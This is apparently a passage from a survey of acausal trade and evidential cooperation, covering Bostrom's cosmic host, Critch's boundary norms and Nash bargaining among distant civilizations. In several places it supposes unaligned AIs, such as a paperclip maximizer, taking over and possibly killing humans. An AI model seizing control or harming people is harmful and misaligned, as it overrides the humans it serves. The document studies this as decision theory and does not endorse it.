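Matolcsi says this is basically acausal trade, in which humans in the successful worlds would give up ten planets to save one. Someone who simply wants as much good as possible should therefore decline, but he would accept because he doesn't want his friends and their children killed. The AI may also lose more than one planet by sparing humans, because doing so could slow its expansion. Using Ord's figures, he estimates that each year of delay makes about one part in five billion of the reachable universe unreachable, and more if aliens are expanding towards us. He thinks less than a ten-millionth of humanity's future resources would be enough to compensate the AI.

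Nate Soares, who cowrote *Functional Decision Theory*, disputed this in the comments. He thinks the simulations add nothing to the argument, because an AI that cares about the world outside its own senses will compare the paperclips it gains with those it loses. That leaves an offer from humans in luckier worlds, and Soares doubts they would have enough resources to make it. If our civilization fails, it may have been so far from succeeding that worlds where the same people succeeded are extremely rare. He puts the limit at about 2^75 (4 × 10^22) failed worlds for each successful one. Beyond that, the survivors couldn't secure one star for each failed world even if they traded away everything they had. Survivors whose history split from ours much earlier may be more common, but they would have far more doomed populations to rescue. An unaligned AI might also get better offers from other bidders.

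Matolcsi replied that history depends too much on chance for such odds. He argued that Soares's own birth was partly due to chance, so if chance events over several decades could hardly affect the outcome, Soares's work on AI safety could hardly affect it either. Soares agreed that over decades different people could be born and history could go differently. He still thought that a population doomed to fail would very rarely succeed with the same people in it.

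Other commenters suggested a much larger insurance pool of many species. Each would agree that, if it survived, it would give resources to unaligned AIs elsewhere in exchange for sparing the species that built them. Suppose one member in a thousand survives and each survivor contributes a millionth of its resources. Each failed member's share is then about a billionth of what a survivor owns. By the estimate above, that would compensate an AI for roughly five years of delay.

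But it isn't clear why a competent civilization would accept humans as members. We can't predict what it will do, so we can't make our promise to help depend on its conduct. In the table's terms, we are offering to help always, and a trader like PrudentBot would take the help and give nothing back. The best answer is that the civilization would be trading with an AI that humans would build if things went well, rather than with people today. That AI could study other civilizations and help only those that would have helped humans. The civilization would be trading with it even in worlds where humans fail and never build it.

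This answer requires the competent civilization to be updateless, meaning that it follows the policy it would have chosen before learning that it survived. Otherwise it has no reason to help the civilizations that failed, because it no longer needs insurance. Even an updateless civilization might prefer to pool its risk with safer species. Failures could also be correlated. If aligning a superintelligence is too hard for any species at our level, most species like us will fail, leaving few survivors to help the rest.

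Soares compared humans who would take credit for such a rescue to a child who sees a firefighter carry someone out of a burning building and says he would do the same if he were big and strong. Later, while he and Matolcsi were working out the terms of a bet Matolcsi had proposed, Soares withdrew an argument that survivors couldn't direct their payments to AIs likely to exist. He conceded that the share of aliens who would pay out of contractual obligation is "not vanishingly small".

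Soares still expects whim to play a large part. People who say they would rescue aliens from unaligned AIs rarely add that they would do so only for aliens who would have rescued humans. Without that condition, the rescue is kindness, and whether aliens are kind doesn't depend on anything we do. This seems to be Soares's strongest point. It also applies to an aligned AI with a galaxy's resources, which would be one of the survivors deciding whom to rescue. Trade gives it a reason to rescue doomed aliens only if they would have rescued humans.

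The survivors would also have to keep their word once the danger had passed. Matolcsi worries that after a million safe years he will no longer think the trade is worth ten planets, so he wants to commit to it now. Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, objected that nothing we do today can bind our future selves, just as an adult would ignore a childhood vow to spend all his money on comic books. Another commenter replied that a young AI would also be unsure whether the humans will hand over the planets, and might give it even odds. The expected reward would then be five planets instead of ten, and the AI should spare humans if s is above 1/6.

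### Bostrom's cosmic host

If many civilizations predict one another, their separate deals might turn into general rules. Bostrom calls whoever would set such rules the "cosmic host", the entity or group whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. It could consist of galactic civilizations, superintelligences, the simulators of our world or a god.

His first premise is that a host probably exists. A large enough universe would contain one, and if we live in a simulation, someone must be running it. He also counts superintelligences that humans may build.

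Next, he supposes that the host doesn't control every region but may care about what happens in those it doesn't control. Some may be out of its reach, and it may choose to leave others alone, as parents might refuse to inject their child with a serum that would make the child want to take over the family farm. The host may care about these regions out of kindness, or because one member wants humans to behave in a certain way, given that a second member predicts what humans do and acts accordingly.

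The host could influence regions it doesn't control by basing its actions in its own region on what it predicts people in those regions will do. This is another case of acausal trade, with humans as the weaker party.

The members of the host may also share norms. They might develop similar values as they mature, or their AI advisers might lead them to similar institutions. Or they might coordinate by modeling one another's choices. Bostrom allows that they might instead be uncoordinated or in conflict.

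He concludes that we would have reason to respect these norms and to make any superintelligence we build a "good cosmic citizen". Such an AI would respect the host's norms and contribute to the good of the host's other members, though it might keep some resources for its own purposes.

Bostrom offers both moral and prudential reasons for deferring to the host. Morally, we may owe it deference as a guest does to a homeowner. Cosmic norms might also be part of what morality is, or the host might understand morality better than a young species does. These moral considerations give an AI no reason to defer if its humans have thought it over and don't care what aliens want.

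We have prudential reasons to conform because our own interests may depend on it. Some involve ordinary cause and effect, since a simulator could end our world or reward us, and an older civilization might one day arrive. The only reason for acausal cooperation among them is that distant members may treat human values better if they predict that our AI will respect theirs. Bostrom notes that some prudential reasons depend on particular kinds of uncertainty, which a better-informed civilization might no longer have. An AI that discovered it was stronger than everyone else would be in the position of the first player on Oesterheld's ladder.

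The argument also depends on many premises, most of which are only claims about what may be true. Suppose a host exists, and each of three further claims has a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it: that the host cares about our region, that it conditions its conduct on ours, and that it has common norms. The chance that all three are true is one in eight. That could justify small concessions, but hardly general deference to norms whose content nobody knows.

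Bostrom suspects that the host would want us to build superintelligence, because an AI could discover and follow the host's norms much better than we can. If so, the host would dislike any delay that made it much more likely that we never build one, but it might accept a pause to solve alignment if this risk was small. He thinks the host probably cares more about how cooperative a new AI is than about which goals it has. Cooperation is easier for an AI whose goals can be satisfied with limited resources, and human values seem to be of this kind. Most of us would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. A human-aligned AI might therefore be more cooperative than an unaligned one that always wants more.

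### Broad norms instead of private deals

Critch describes in more detail what the norms might contain, starting with a simple trade in which one civilization makes beautiful paperclips for another that values them, and the other gives animals happy lives in return. He thinks such one-to-one deals are inefficient, and that a civilization would do better to work out what the others value as a group and produce that, because many of them would then reward it at once. The civilizations could also agree on norms against harming one another, and refuse to trade with those who break them.

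Critch's main candidate for such a norm is respect for boundaries. He defines a boundary as anything that keeps two regions roughly separate causally, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence or a national border. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. Most people think that getting someone's consent before entering their home matters more than following fashion, and Critch thinks this is because only the first concerns a boundary. Under this norm, aliens should get our consent before they visit Earth, and distant civilizations should get it before they fill our region with copies of themselves.

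If this is right, the AI would devote very little to the music. Hardly anyone else wants it, so the AI would do better to use the star for something that thousands of civilizations value. It would mostly help aliens by showing restraint. Critch expects the norms to let species go on existing, since most species want to, so humans could still benefit. But he strongly suspects that AIs wouldn't automatically discover and obey these norms, so he doesn't think the norms make AI safe.

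The reviewer who doubted the proofs agrees that civilizations should consider the acausal economy as a whole, but thinks it is far from clear that boundaries are important, since Critch has produced few mathematical models to support the claim. Real norms might depend on facts we know nothing about. For example, most civilizations might hate logarithmic spirals and have a norm against them. Norms might also fail to protect us. Powerful agents have less to fear from others and so less reason to be nice, and they might not regard humans as advanced enough to count. They might even class us as defectors because of how we treat animals.

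### Would distant civilizations care, and would they agree?

Bostrom's and Critch's arguments both depend on there being many capable civilizations that take an interest in places they don't control. Advanced civilizations might not be like that. Some might stop growing when coordination across light years became too difficult. Others might hide for fear of attack, or lie dormant for billions of years until the universe is colder and computing takes less energy. A civilization might also have ethical objections to interfering with others.

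The usual reply is that a few expansionist civilizations, or even a splinter group from a quiet one, could come to control most of the resources. This is a good reason to expect powerful expanders somewhere. But a civilization can want galaxies for itself without universe-wide values, in which case it has no reason to trade.

Even civilizations that do care might not arrive at the same norms. Other intelligent animals, such as octopuses and dolphins, never developed anything like human technology, so our way of thinking may not be a typical result of evolution. Civilizations with very different minds could have incompatible decision theories and find one another hard to predict. AI might reduce these differences, because any civilization that relies on AI advisers needs them to be reliable and open to checking. But AIs built under very different conditions might still disagree.

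A few norms could plausibly appeal to any reflective and cooperative civilization: keeping beliefs accurate, preventing extreme suffering, seeking compromises that benefit everyone, and avoiding irreversible damage. But such civilizations may be a small minority, in which case their agreements would have little influence on the rest. And if one power can impose its rules on everyone else with little effort or risk, those rules are a form of domination rather than norms. Weaker civilizations might obey out of fear, but the dominant one would not need to offer them anything in return.

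To settle these questions, an AI would need to know how often evolution produces civilizations that care about distant places, and whether such civilizations usually agree. It couldn't learn this from decision theory alone. Simulations could help, but they would depend on assumptions about biology and history that the AI might be able to test on only one inhabited planet.

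## Whose values would count

Acausal cooperation is a reason for an AI to give weight to an agent's values only if that agent is cooperating too and something the AI does can matter to it. Direct moral concern is broader, since it can extend to any alien that can suffer or flourish. The cooperative reason therefore excludes some aliens who seem to deserve help, and it applies to some agents most humans would dislike.

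### What a partner has to be like

A partner has to care about outcomes. An agent that wants only to keep its own promises, or to have a calm state of mind, gains nothing from what happens in our galaxy. But a partner doesn't have to be a consequentialist, someone who thinks results are what make acts right or wrong. Only 23.6% of philosophers in a survey Oesterheld cites described their ethics that way, but he points out that people who follow moral rules usually care about results too. Someone who would never commit murder normally also wants there to be fewer murders, and a distant civilization could help with that.

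The partner also has to care about outcomes in our part of the universe, though we don't have to care about its part. Oesterheld's example is Luca, who cares only about conscious experience and believes that computation alone can't produce it. Luca thinks some other universes consist entirely of computation, so nothing in them matters to him. Their inhabitants can't do anything for him, but they can reason about correlated choices, and they may care what happens in his universe. Oesterheld thinks Luca should still help them if he can do so easily, since the help needn't be mutual.

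Some wants can't be met from a distance. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a list of answers to common objections, gives the example of agents who want to eat ice cream themselves. But we can help agents who want our region to contain lots of green triangles because they find that funny. Oesterheld would count every preference that guides an agent's choices, moral or not, because a cooperator that ignored aliens' non-moral aims should expect aliens to ignore its own. The music therefore counts even if the civilization that wants it considers it a matter of taste.

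Other agents are hard to help because they are so good at achieving their own goals. Oesterheld imagines civilizations of brilliant mathematicians who want someone, somewhere, to prove interesting theorems. They would probably find any proof we could find, and proving a theorem a second time adds nothing by their values. Agents who know that nobody can help them also have less reason to cooperate.

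A partner must also be a cooperator. Cooperators lose nothing by excluding non-cooperators, since the rule excludes none of them, and they can give one another the resources that would have gone to outsiders. Stricter rules are riskier, because agents who reason in the same way might adopt rules that exclude the AI. For example, if the AI helped only civilizations that control at least one galaxy, those agents might require ten.

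An agent can count as a fellow cooperator even if the evidential link runs only one way. Suppose A's choice is evidence about B's, B's is evidence about C's, and C's is evidence about A's, but not the reverse. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* tentatively concludes that A should help C. The likely reason is that if A helps the agent whose choice is evidence about its own, B should do the same and help A. If A helped B instead, B would follow the same rule and help C, and A would get nothing.

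### Four cases

These conditions often disagree with direct moral concern:

| | Direct moral concern | Cooperative weight |
|---|---|---|
| **A peaceful civilization that cares only about its own region** | Its people matter | None while it is out of reach |
| **Alien animals** | Their suffering matters | Only as much as cooperators care about them |
| **A cooperating AI whose makers would reject its values** | Probably little for its aims | Its values count, whatever its makers think |
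| **A cooperating civilization too weak to return any benefit** | Its people matter | Its values count like anyone else's |

A distant civilization might have abolished war and poverty but care about nothing beyond its own few stars. Someone who cared directly about its people would be glad that it exists. But it would be no better a partner in cooperation than the Namuhs, because nothing the AI does here is good or bad by the civilization's values.

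Whether a civilization with purely local values counts can depend on whether the AI's spacecraft can reach it. Even the most inward-looking civilization cares what visitors do to its home, and it may spare weaker neighbors because doing so is evidence that stronger visitors will spare it. If it spares them for this reason, it is cooperating, and the AI has a reason to leave it alone.

Alien animals can't reason about correlated choices, so they don't cooperate acausally. Neither do young children, or a causal decision theorist who would defect even against her own copy. Oesterheld still cares about all of them and expects that most people do too. This is one of his reasons for denying that superrationality can replace morality.

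Animals can still count indirectly. Oesterheld describes a civilization of billions of happy, law-abiding, art-producing aliens who enslave or kill trillions of less intelligent aliens every year. He suspects that many of the distant agents who care about ugly-looking aliens would also care about the less intelligent ones, and would judge this civilization harshly. They might judge humans the same way for how we treat animals. If he is right, an AI that wants to benefit cooperators should protect animals in its own region even if its humans don't care about them.

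But this protection depends on what cooperators think, which the amount of suffering doesn't determine. Many people on Earth admire wild nature and want to preserve it, even though wild animals often have bad lives. If most cooperators felt that way, the AI could have a cooperative reason to leave the animals as they are, even where direct concern for them would be a reason to intervene.

In the third case, a species tries to build an AI to look after its gardens but gets one that wants paperclips. The AI takes over, thinks about decision theory and starts cooperating with distant agents. Its makers would be appalled by what it wants, but that isn't a reason to exclude it. The makers may count too, if they would have cooperated. Oesterheld wonders whether cooperating AIs would give extra weight to the values of those who originally held all the power, but he describes this as an intuition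 he has no argument for.

The same reasoning seems to include Oesterheld's sadists, who cooperate with one another to get more hours of torturing. In practice the AI would rarely have reason to help them, because torture is very bad by human values and most other cooperators would presumably object. But the sadists' values would only be outweighed, whereas many moral views would exclude them for being cruel.

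A weak civilization's values count because this kind of cooperation requires no reciprocity. The civilization may lack technology or information. Oesterheld imagines universes with such simple laws that their inhabitants have little reason to believe in any other universe, so they cooperate superrationally only with their neighbors. He thinks better-informed cooperators should help them anyway, partly because there may be agents who could help the better-informed and whose values the better-informed have never thought of.

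It is less clear what to do about a civilization that is weak because it is young and hasn't yet thought about cooperation. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* reproduces an email in which Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggests that it is better to be nice to those who would have been nice to you if your positions had been reversed. A young civilization could meet that standard, but the AI would have to predict how the civilization would behave if it controlled a galaxy.

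### Evolved aliens and misaligned AIs

The paperclip AI may not be unusual. In *Values and non-causal reasoning of superintelligent AIs*, Oesterheld expects many long-lasting civilizations to build AIs more intelligent than themselves, because evolved minds aren't designed for frequent maintenance or improvement. If many of these projects go wrong, misaligned AIs could control a large share of the universe's resources, so whether they are partners in acausal cooperation would matter a great deal.

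Finnveden considers misaligned AIs separately from evolved aliens. An AI that fills its galaxy with music for a species of music lovers counts as aligned, however strange its aims may be to us, and helping it is the same as helping the species. An AI that fills its galaxy with paperclips is misaligned because no species wanted them.

He distinguishes misaligned AIs from evolved aliens partly because humans may soon build a misaligned AI by accident, which may give us unusual opportunities to help or harm the values such AIs have. He also thinks evolved aliens probably resemble us more, so our choices are better evidence about them. He is unsure whether our choices are evidence about misaligned AIs at all. Even an AI that reasoned much as we do wouldn't be a partner if it didn't care about distant regions or didn't accept the argument for cooperating.

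In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Finnveden asks how much more reason there would be to help distant civilizations in general if the partners in acausal cooperation included misaligned AIs as well as evolved aliens. He tentatively answers, "Not much more."

These judgments about human choices may not apply to a human-aligned AI deciding how to allocate a galaxy. If such an AI has more in common with other AIs than with evolved minds, Finnveden's argument from similarity could even be a reason to favor misaligned AIs over evolved aliens who never built AI. His doubts about whether misaligned AIs care about distant regions would still apply.

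### Guessing what distant agents want

To help anyone, the AI needs some idea of what they want, but it can ignore much of what matters to them in daily life. Oesterheld distinguishes "near values", which concern one's own surroundings, from "far values", which concern distant places. For example, many people who want cannabis to be legal would be uncomfortable if their own daughter smoked it regularly. An alien's views about its family are near values, so the AI can learn little from them about what the alien wants done in our galaxy.

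The AI also has to decide whether to follow what aliens want now or what they would want if they knew more. Someone who asks for a glass of water without knowing that it is poisoned doesn't really want to drink it. But correcting other people's preferences is risky. A mother might reason that everyone would put her son's welfare first if they spent enough time with him. An AI could similarly persuade itself that aliens would, on reflection, want whatever humans want, which would conveniently let it cooperate while giving up little. Oesterheld proposes correcting each agent's values only in ways that the agent would approve of, though he admits that identifying those ways would be very hard.

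Humans are the only available sample of the kind of beings whose values might count. In 2013, the psychologist Paul Bain and colleagues asked people to imagine society in 2050 after a change such as legal marijuana or a large increase in the number of atheists. People supported a change if they thought it would make future people more caring and moral. Expected effects on crime, poverty or economic development mattered much less consistently. If humans think about distant civilizations as they do about the distant future, they may care most about whether aliens are kind. Oesterheld treats the result as an illustration. The participants may have valued kindness only because it makes people better off, and findings in social psychology often fail to replicate.

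It would be more useful to know what cooperators value, but few humans have seriously considered the argument. Users of LessWrong, an online forum where some of the non-causal decision theories originated, are a rough substitute. In the site's 2012 and 2013 surveys, about ten times as many users said they would take one box in Newcomb's problem as said they would take both. Users are also overwhelmingly liberal and care more about animals than most people do. But Oesterheld warns that the first people to take up an idea are often atypical, as computer users were in 1970. Among philosophers, answers to Newcomb's problem are only very weakly correlated with other views, and hardly at all with what they would do about a runaway trolley, which is mild evidence that a person's decision theory is a poor guide to their values.

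Studying humans alone can't show which human values are common among aliens, so Oesterheld suggests checking each value against what is known about evolution. In many social species, evolution probably favors concern for others who can reciprocate, so he is fairly confident that many aliens want at least some other agents to get what they want. Attachment to the Bible or the United States depends on accidents of history, so hardly any aliens will share it. Checking values this way can mislead, because people are good at inventing evolutionary explanations for whatever they already value.

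Cultural evolution affects which members of a species become cooperators. The cooperators may tend to be curious and comfortable with odd thought experiments. Individuals whose values are unusual in their own society may also be overrepresented, because they have more to gain from compromise.

Some civilizations also never become powerful enough to matter. In *Civilizational filters and distribution of values in the multiverse*, Oesterheld considers what might stop them. If most destroy themselves in wars, the survivors will tend to be peaceful. If many lose control of their AIs, power will go to those that are careful and good at coordinating. If many never want to leave home, the adventurous will end up with most of the resources. Asteroid impacts wouldn't favor any particular values. He calls these claims speculative, and the obstacles don't all favor the same kind of civilization.

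### Aims that most civilizations share

The AI can avoid some of this guesswork by serving aims that are probably widespread. Finnveden guesses that aliens would prefer to have more space and to deal with cooperative rather than aggressive agents. Oesterheld adds that nearly everyone regards war, premature death and extinction as bad.

Preventing suffering may be another such aim. Finnveden points out that some people have a complicated, very human idea of a good future but a simple idea of a bad one, because suffering is enough to make a future bad. Many more aliens might share their idea of a bad future than their idea of a good one. In his example, ten times as many agents share your view of suffering as share your view of a good future, but your choices are only half as good evidence about them. Reducing suffering then becomes five times as valuable, relative to building your ideal future,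 as it would otherwise be.

But an aim isn't a good target just because it is common. Loyalty may be common among civilizations, but each is loyal to something different, so the AI can't serve them all by promoting loyalty to any one of those things. Helping a religion or political movement that many people love may do no good on balance if many others hate it. Some agents may care only about things that nobody else wants. They would lose from an arrangement that moved resources to shared aims, so they would have no reason to join it.

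### Is a rough guess good enough?

A rough guess at alien values might be useless if those values are fragile, as Eliezer Yudkowsky argues human values are. He imagines a mind with nearly all our values but not our dislike of boredom. It might replay one perfect experience forever, and we would find almost nothing worthwhile in that future. If alien values are also fragile, an AI could devote a star to making music for a civilization and get some detail wrong that makes the music worthless to them.

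Oesterheld thinks values are less fragile than that. A universe of endlessly repeated happiness may be dull, but it is much better than one full of misery. The AI also doesn't have to satisfy any particular species. If civilizations' values lie close together and cover every variation, a guess that is wrong for one civilization will probably please another. If they form small clusters with large gaps between them, a slightly wrong guess may please none of them. He doesn't claim to know which is true.

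He calls the evidence from human cooperators "very weak", and expects that we can make educated guesses about alien values but not describe them in detail. Some critics conclude that cooperation is useless in practice because we will never know how common any alien value system is. They say we should just pursue our own values.

Oesterheld answers in part that some useful actions don't require this knowledge. Humans today can help ensure that later decision-makers, who will know more, are able and willing to cooperate. This answer doesn't help the AI with the galaxy, because that AI is the later decision-maker.

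He also answers that we don't know how common our own values are either. If everyone on Earth had always agreed about what matters, we might reasonably give little weight to any other specific set of values. But people disagree a lot, and whatever your values are, others are probably about as common on Earth, so you have no special reason to think yours are the ones that are common elsewhere.

This is a good reply to someone who wants to ignore everyone else's values, but it is less helpful to the civilization that wants music. The disagreements among humans on Earth are evidence that minds like ours can come to hold the values that other humans hold. Finnveden notes that we have no comparable evidence for values that nobody on Earth holds. An AI that followed Oesterheld's reasoning might therefore start with the aims of human minorities, which it could study in detail and which some distant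 civilizations probably share.

Uncertainty also reduces the expected benefit of helping, but may not eliminate it. Suppose a star is worth 1 unit by human values and 100 units to the music lovers. If the AI thinks there is a 5% chance that such a civilization exists and cooperates, the expected benefit is 5 units, and under Oesterheld's simple rule for perfectly correlated agents, the AI should still give up the star. At a 0.5% chance, the expected benefit is half a unit, and the AI should keep the star.

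## How much weight alien values would get

Once the AI knows whose values count, it still has to work out how much weight to give each. In the donation game every player faced the same choice, so equal treatment was the obvious deal. Real civilizations differ in what they own, what they want and how well they can help one another. They need a rule for dividing the gains from cooperation, and since they can't talk to one another, each has to arrive at the same rule alone.

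### Three players and six cakes

Oesterheld illustrates the problem with an example in which three players' decisions are strongly correlated. Player 1 owns a strawberry cake and a vanilla cake, and likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. Player 2 owns three vanilla cakes but likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla. Player 3 owns one strawberry cake and likes both flavors equally. They all know this. Each can send the others any amount of cake, but only once, and they can't communicate.

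Suppose a cake is worth 1 point to a player in the flavor they like less, and 1 point in either flavor to player 3. Many exchanges would make everyone better off, including these two:

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyone keeps their own cake** | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| **Exchange A** | 6 (three vanilla) | 4 (one strawberry) | 2 (one of each) |
| **Exchange B** | 4 (two vanilla) | 8 (two strawberry) | 2 (two vanilla) |

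Player 1 prefers A and player 2 prefers B. Both exchanges are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other division would be better for one player without being worse for another, so efficiency gives no reason to choose one over the other. If the players aim for different exchanges, they lose some of the gains. For example, if player 3 follows B while player 2 follows A, player 3 gives away a strawberry cake, gets one vanilla cake back and is no better off.

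In principle, an EDT agent picks the act with the best expected result. But Oesterheld points out that when the players' situations differ, it isn't clear what an act is evidence of. For example, it isn't clear how much vanilla player 1 should expect in return if she sends player 2 a strawberry cake.

### One utility function for everyone

Oesterheld proposes that all cooperators, each in its own location, pursue the same compromise utility function, a weighted sum of all their aims. A human-aligned AI would then do whatever scores highest on this function, expecting that distant agents are doing the same.

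The reason for using a weighted sum is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It needs one main assumption: if every cooperator likes one prospect at least as much as another, the compromise ranks it at least as high. The compromise must then be equivalent to

u* = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ

Here uᵢ measures how well things go by cooperator i's values, and λᵢ ≥ 0 is the weight on those values. The theorem doesn't specify how large the weights should be, so an AI that put all the weight on human values would satisfy it.

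If each cooperator's values add up across places, so does the weighted sum of those values, and each cooperator can pursue that sum locally without knowing exactly what the others are doing. The weighted sum is less useful for values that don't add up. In a puzzle Oesterheld adapts from Hofstadter, twenty people can each send in their name, and if exactly five do, those five win $1 billion each. The players can all agree to maximize total winnings, but none of them can work out from that goal whether to send in their own name. The best they can do is to each send in their name with probability 1/4, which wins the money about 20% of the time.

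Oesterheld argues that cooperators should not tilt the weights toward their own values. In his example, two agents in identical positions can each take x units for themselves or give slightly more than x to the other. If both favor their own values even a little, both will sometimes keep the x units and end up with less than if both had given. He was only moderately confident that tilting the weights always wastes something. Treutlein later proved that it does for values that add up across places, provided each agent can trade one aim against another smoothly.

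Suppose the human-aligned AI could produce 3 more units of music by giving up 1 unit of human value, while a distant AI that wants music could produce 1 unit of human value by giving up 1 unit of music. If the human-aligned AI gives up 1 unit and the music AI gives up 2, human values and music each gain 1 unit. Mutual gains like this remain possible until both AIs can exchange human value for music at the same rate, which happens when they maximize the same weighted sum of the two.

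An agent that weights value systems impartially needn't put equal effort into promoting each one. Oesterheld notes that if the agent is very unsure what the holders of some value system want, that system will have little influence on its decisions even with a high weight.

### Putting values on a common scale

Utilities have no natural unit, so weighting them equally may be less fair than it seems. Player 2 could count a strawberry cake as 400 points and a vanilla cake as 100 without changing any of her own choices, and her preferences would then dominate an equally weighted sum.

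One remedy is to set everyone's worst outcome to 0 and their best to 1. Oesterheld objects that some parties would have no reason to accept the result. A millionaire who compromised with a beggar on these terms would spend half his fortune on the beggar's wishes and get very little back. The method also gives some kinds of values more weight than others. If one agent cares almost entirely about a rarely attainable state of the world, and another just sorts outcomes into good and bad, most decisions will favor the second agent.

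Oesterheld would prefer weights that give everyone the same expected gain, though he is unsure how to measure that gain. He suggests variance normalization as a promising line of research. This method rescales each utility function so that all of them vary equally across possible outcomes. Under certain assumptions, it gives every party the same voting power.

Treutlein objects that variance normalization can leave a party worse off than no deal. In his example, player 1 can give up 1 unit to provide player 2 with 3. Player 2's only alternative to serving herself would cost her 1 unit and player 1 three:

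| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both serve themselves** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Only player 1 changes course** | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| **Only player 2 changes course** | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| **Both change course** | −4 | 2 | −2 |

If all four outcomes are weighted equally, the two players' utilities already have the same variance, so normalizing leaves their relative scale unchanged. The sum of their utilities is highest when player 1 helps, but he loses 1 unit by helping and gets nothing in return.

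No outcome in this game is better for player 1 than 0, so he can't gain from a bargain. The example shows that variance normalization can't account for this and requires him to make a sacrifice anyway. With more civilizations, player 1's sacrifice might be worthwhile as evidence that another civilization is helping him, but the calculation would then have to include that civilization.

Oesterheld had already conceded that no choice of weights reliably benefits all three cake owners. Maximizing a weighted sum gives each flavor to whoever gets the most weighted points from it. With two flavors and three players, at least one player gets no cake unless there is a tie, and then the sum is the same however the tied players split the flavor.

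### The Nash bargaining solution

Treutlein recommends choosing the outcome directly and working out the weights afterwards. His preferred method is the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. Let d₁ be what player 1 would get without a deal and x₁ what she gets with one, and similarly for the others. The solution is the achievable outcome that leaves nobody below their fallback and maximizes the product of the gains:

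(x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂) × … × (xₙ − dₙ)

The choice of units doesn't affect which division scores highest, because counting player 2's points in hundreds multiplies every product by the same number. For the cakes, exchange A scores 3 × 1 × 1 = 3 and exchange B scores 1 × 5 × 1 = 5. The best division scores about 6.2 and gives player 1 about 2.4 vanilla cakes, player 2 about 1.7 strawberry cakes and player 3 the rest. This seems fair, since each player gains the equivalent of eleven-twelfths of a cake in a flavor they like best.

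The solution also follows from a few plausible requirements. The outcome should be Pareto optimal, shouldn't depend on units or on how the players are labeled, and shouldn't change if options nobody would have chosen disappear. In a standard model of haggling, players take turns making offers, and talks may break down after each refusal. As the risk of breakdown becomes very small, the outcome of this model approaches the same solution.

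Civilizations that can't communicate need a rule the others are likely to pick too. A choice that stands out in this way is called a focal point, or Schelling point. Treutlein argues that the Nash bargaining solution is a good candidate because it is a simple formula with several independent justifications, and that if humans settle on it, similar agents probably will too. His literature searches found more than ten times as many papers on it as on its main rival, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, though he admits that Nash's fame and early start may explain this. A formula's popularity among human economists is weak evidence about what aliens would choose, and Treutlein describes his argument as a judgment of psychological plausibility.

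Treutlein also prefers Nash's solution because it takes account of how many agents share an aim. Suppose two players have the same aim, a third has a different one, and cooperation produces 1 extra unit to divide between the aims. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of the most they could have gained, so each aim gets half. Nash's solution gives two-thirds to the shared aim. When agents are uncertain about one another, he uses a version that weights each type of agent by how common it was expected to be beforehand, so dividing a group into two subgroups with the same aims doesn't change the outcome.

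The timing of the agreement also matters. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a machine will make either strawberry or vanilla cakes. One agent gets two points from a strawberry cake and one from a vanilla cake, and the other has the opposite taste. Each can send itself one cake or send the other 1.2 cakes. If the flavors are equally likely and the agents fix equal weights before learning the flavor, all the cake goes to whoever likes that flavor better, and each agent can expect 2.2 points. If they wait and then choose weights that suit the known flavor, each sends the other 1.2 cakes and can expect only 1.8 points. Without any cooperation, each can expect 1.5.

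Oesterheld concludes that cooperators should fix the weights early and keep to them, even if they later learn that the weights disadvantage their own values. He doubts that anyone will learn enough about the whole universe to change the weights much, but an AI that simulated thousands of civilizations might learn enough.

### What each side can expect

To work out whether a deal benefits everyone, Treutlein sorts agents into types according to their values and circumstances. For values that add up across places, the expected-utility formula given earlier in words becomes, for an agent of type t,

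EU(t) = u(t→t) + (n − 1) × Σ p(s | t) × u(s→t)

- n is the number of agents.
- u(s→t) is how much good an agent of type s does by the values of type t, if it follows the plan under consideration. So u(t→t) is what the agent produces for itself.
- p(s | t) is the probability, according to an agent of type t, that a randomly chosen other agent is of type s.
- Σ means adding up over all types s, including t itself.

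Suppose there are two equally common types of agent, and everyone's choices match. A helpful act is worth 2 units to both types, while a selfish act is worth 3 to the agent's own type and nothing to the other. With one other agent, helping is worth 2 + 2 = 4 and acting selfishly is worth 3 + ½ × 3 = 4.5, so selfishness is better. With ten others, helping is worth 2 + 10 × 2 = 22 and acting selfishly is worth 3 + 10 × ½ × 3 = 18, so helping is better.

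When n is large enough to ignore what an agent produces for itself, a deal benefits type t if

Σ p(s | t) × G(s→t) > p(t | t) × L(t)

The sum now covers only the other types. G(s→t) is how much more good, by t's values, an agent of type s does under the deal than it would by serving its own values. L(t) is how much less good, by its own values, an agent of type t does under the deal. In the example, ½ × 2 is greater than ½ × 1, so the deal is worthwhile.

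Treutlein warns that the shortcut may fail if there are almost as many types as agents. If every civilization wants something different, few others share or serve any given aim, and an agent's own contribution is no longer negligible. He also assumes that everyone has the same prior beliefs about how common each type is, an assumption he considers unrealistic, at least for humans.

### Beliefs that would support a deal

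In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing only its own choice. In Treutlein's model, every agent in such an equilibrium serves only its own values. He represents evidential reasoning with dependency equilibria, an idea from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn.

A dependency equilibrium is a set of shared beliefs about how everyone's choices are correlated. Any choice that has some probability under those beliefs must be at least as good for the agent as any alternative, given what each choice would indicate about what the others choose. For example, if two players in a prisoner's dilemma believe that they will choose alike, each expects a better payoff from cooperating than from defecting, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium.

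If a player is certain to cooperate, there is no well-defined answer to what defecting would indicate. The definition therefore starts with beliefs that give every choice some probability, then lets the probability of the unchosen choices shrink toward zero.

Treutlein proves a "folk theorem", named after similar results about repeated games, which says that any plan is a dependency equilibrium if it gives every type at least as much as it would get if all agents served themselves. The proof makes such a plan work by choosing beliefs under which an agent that departs from it should conclude that the others are serving themselves. The Nash bargaining solution is therefore a dependency equilibrium when universal selfishness is the fallback.

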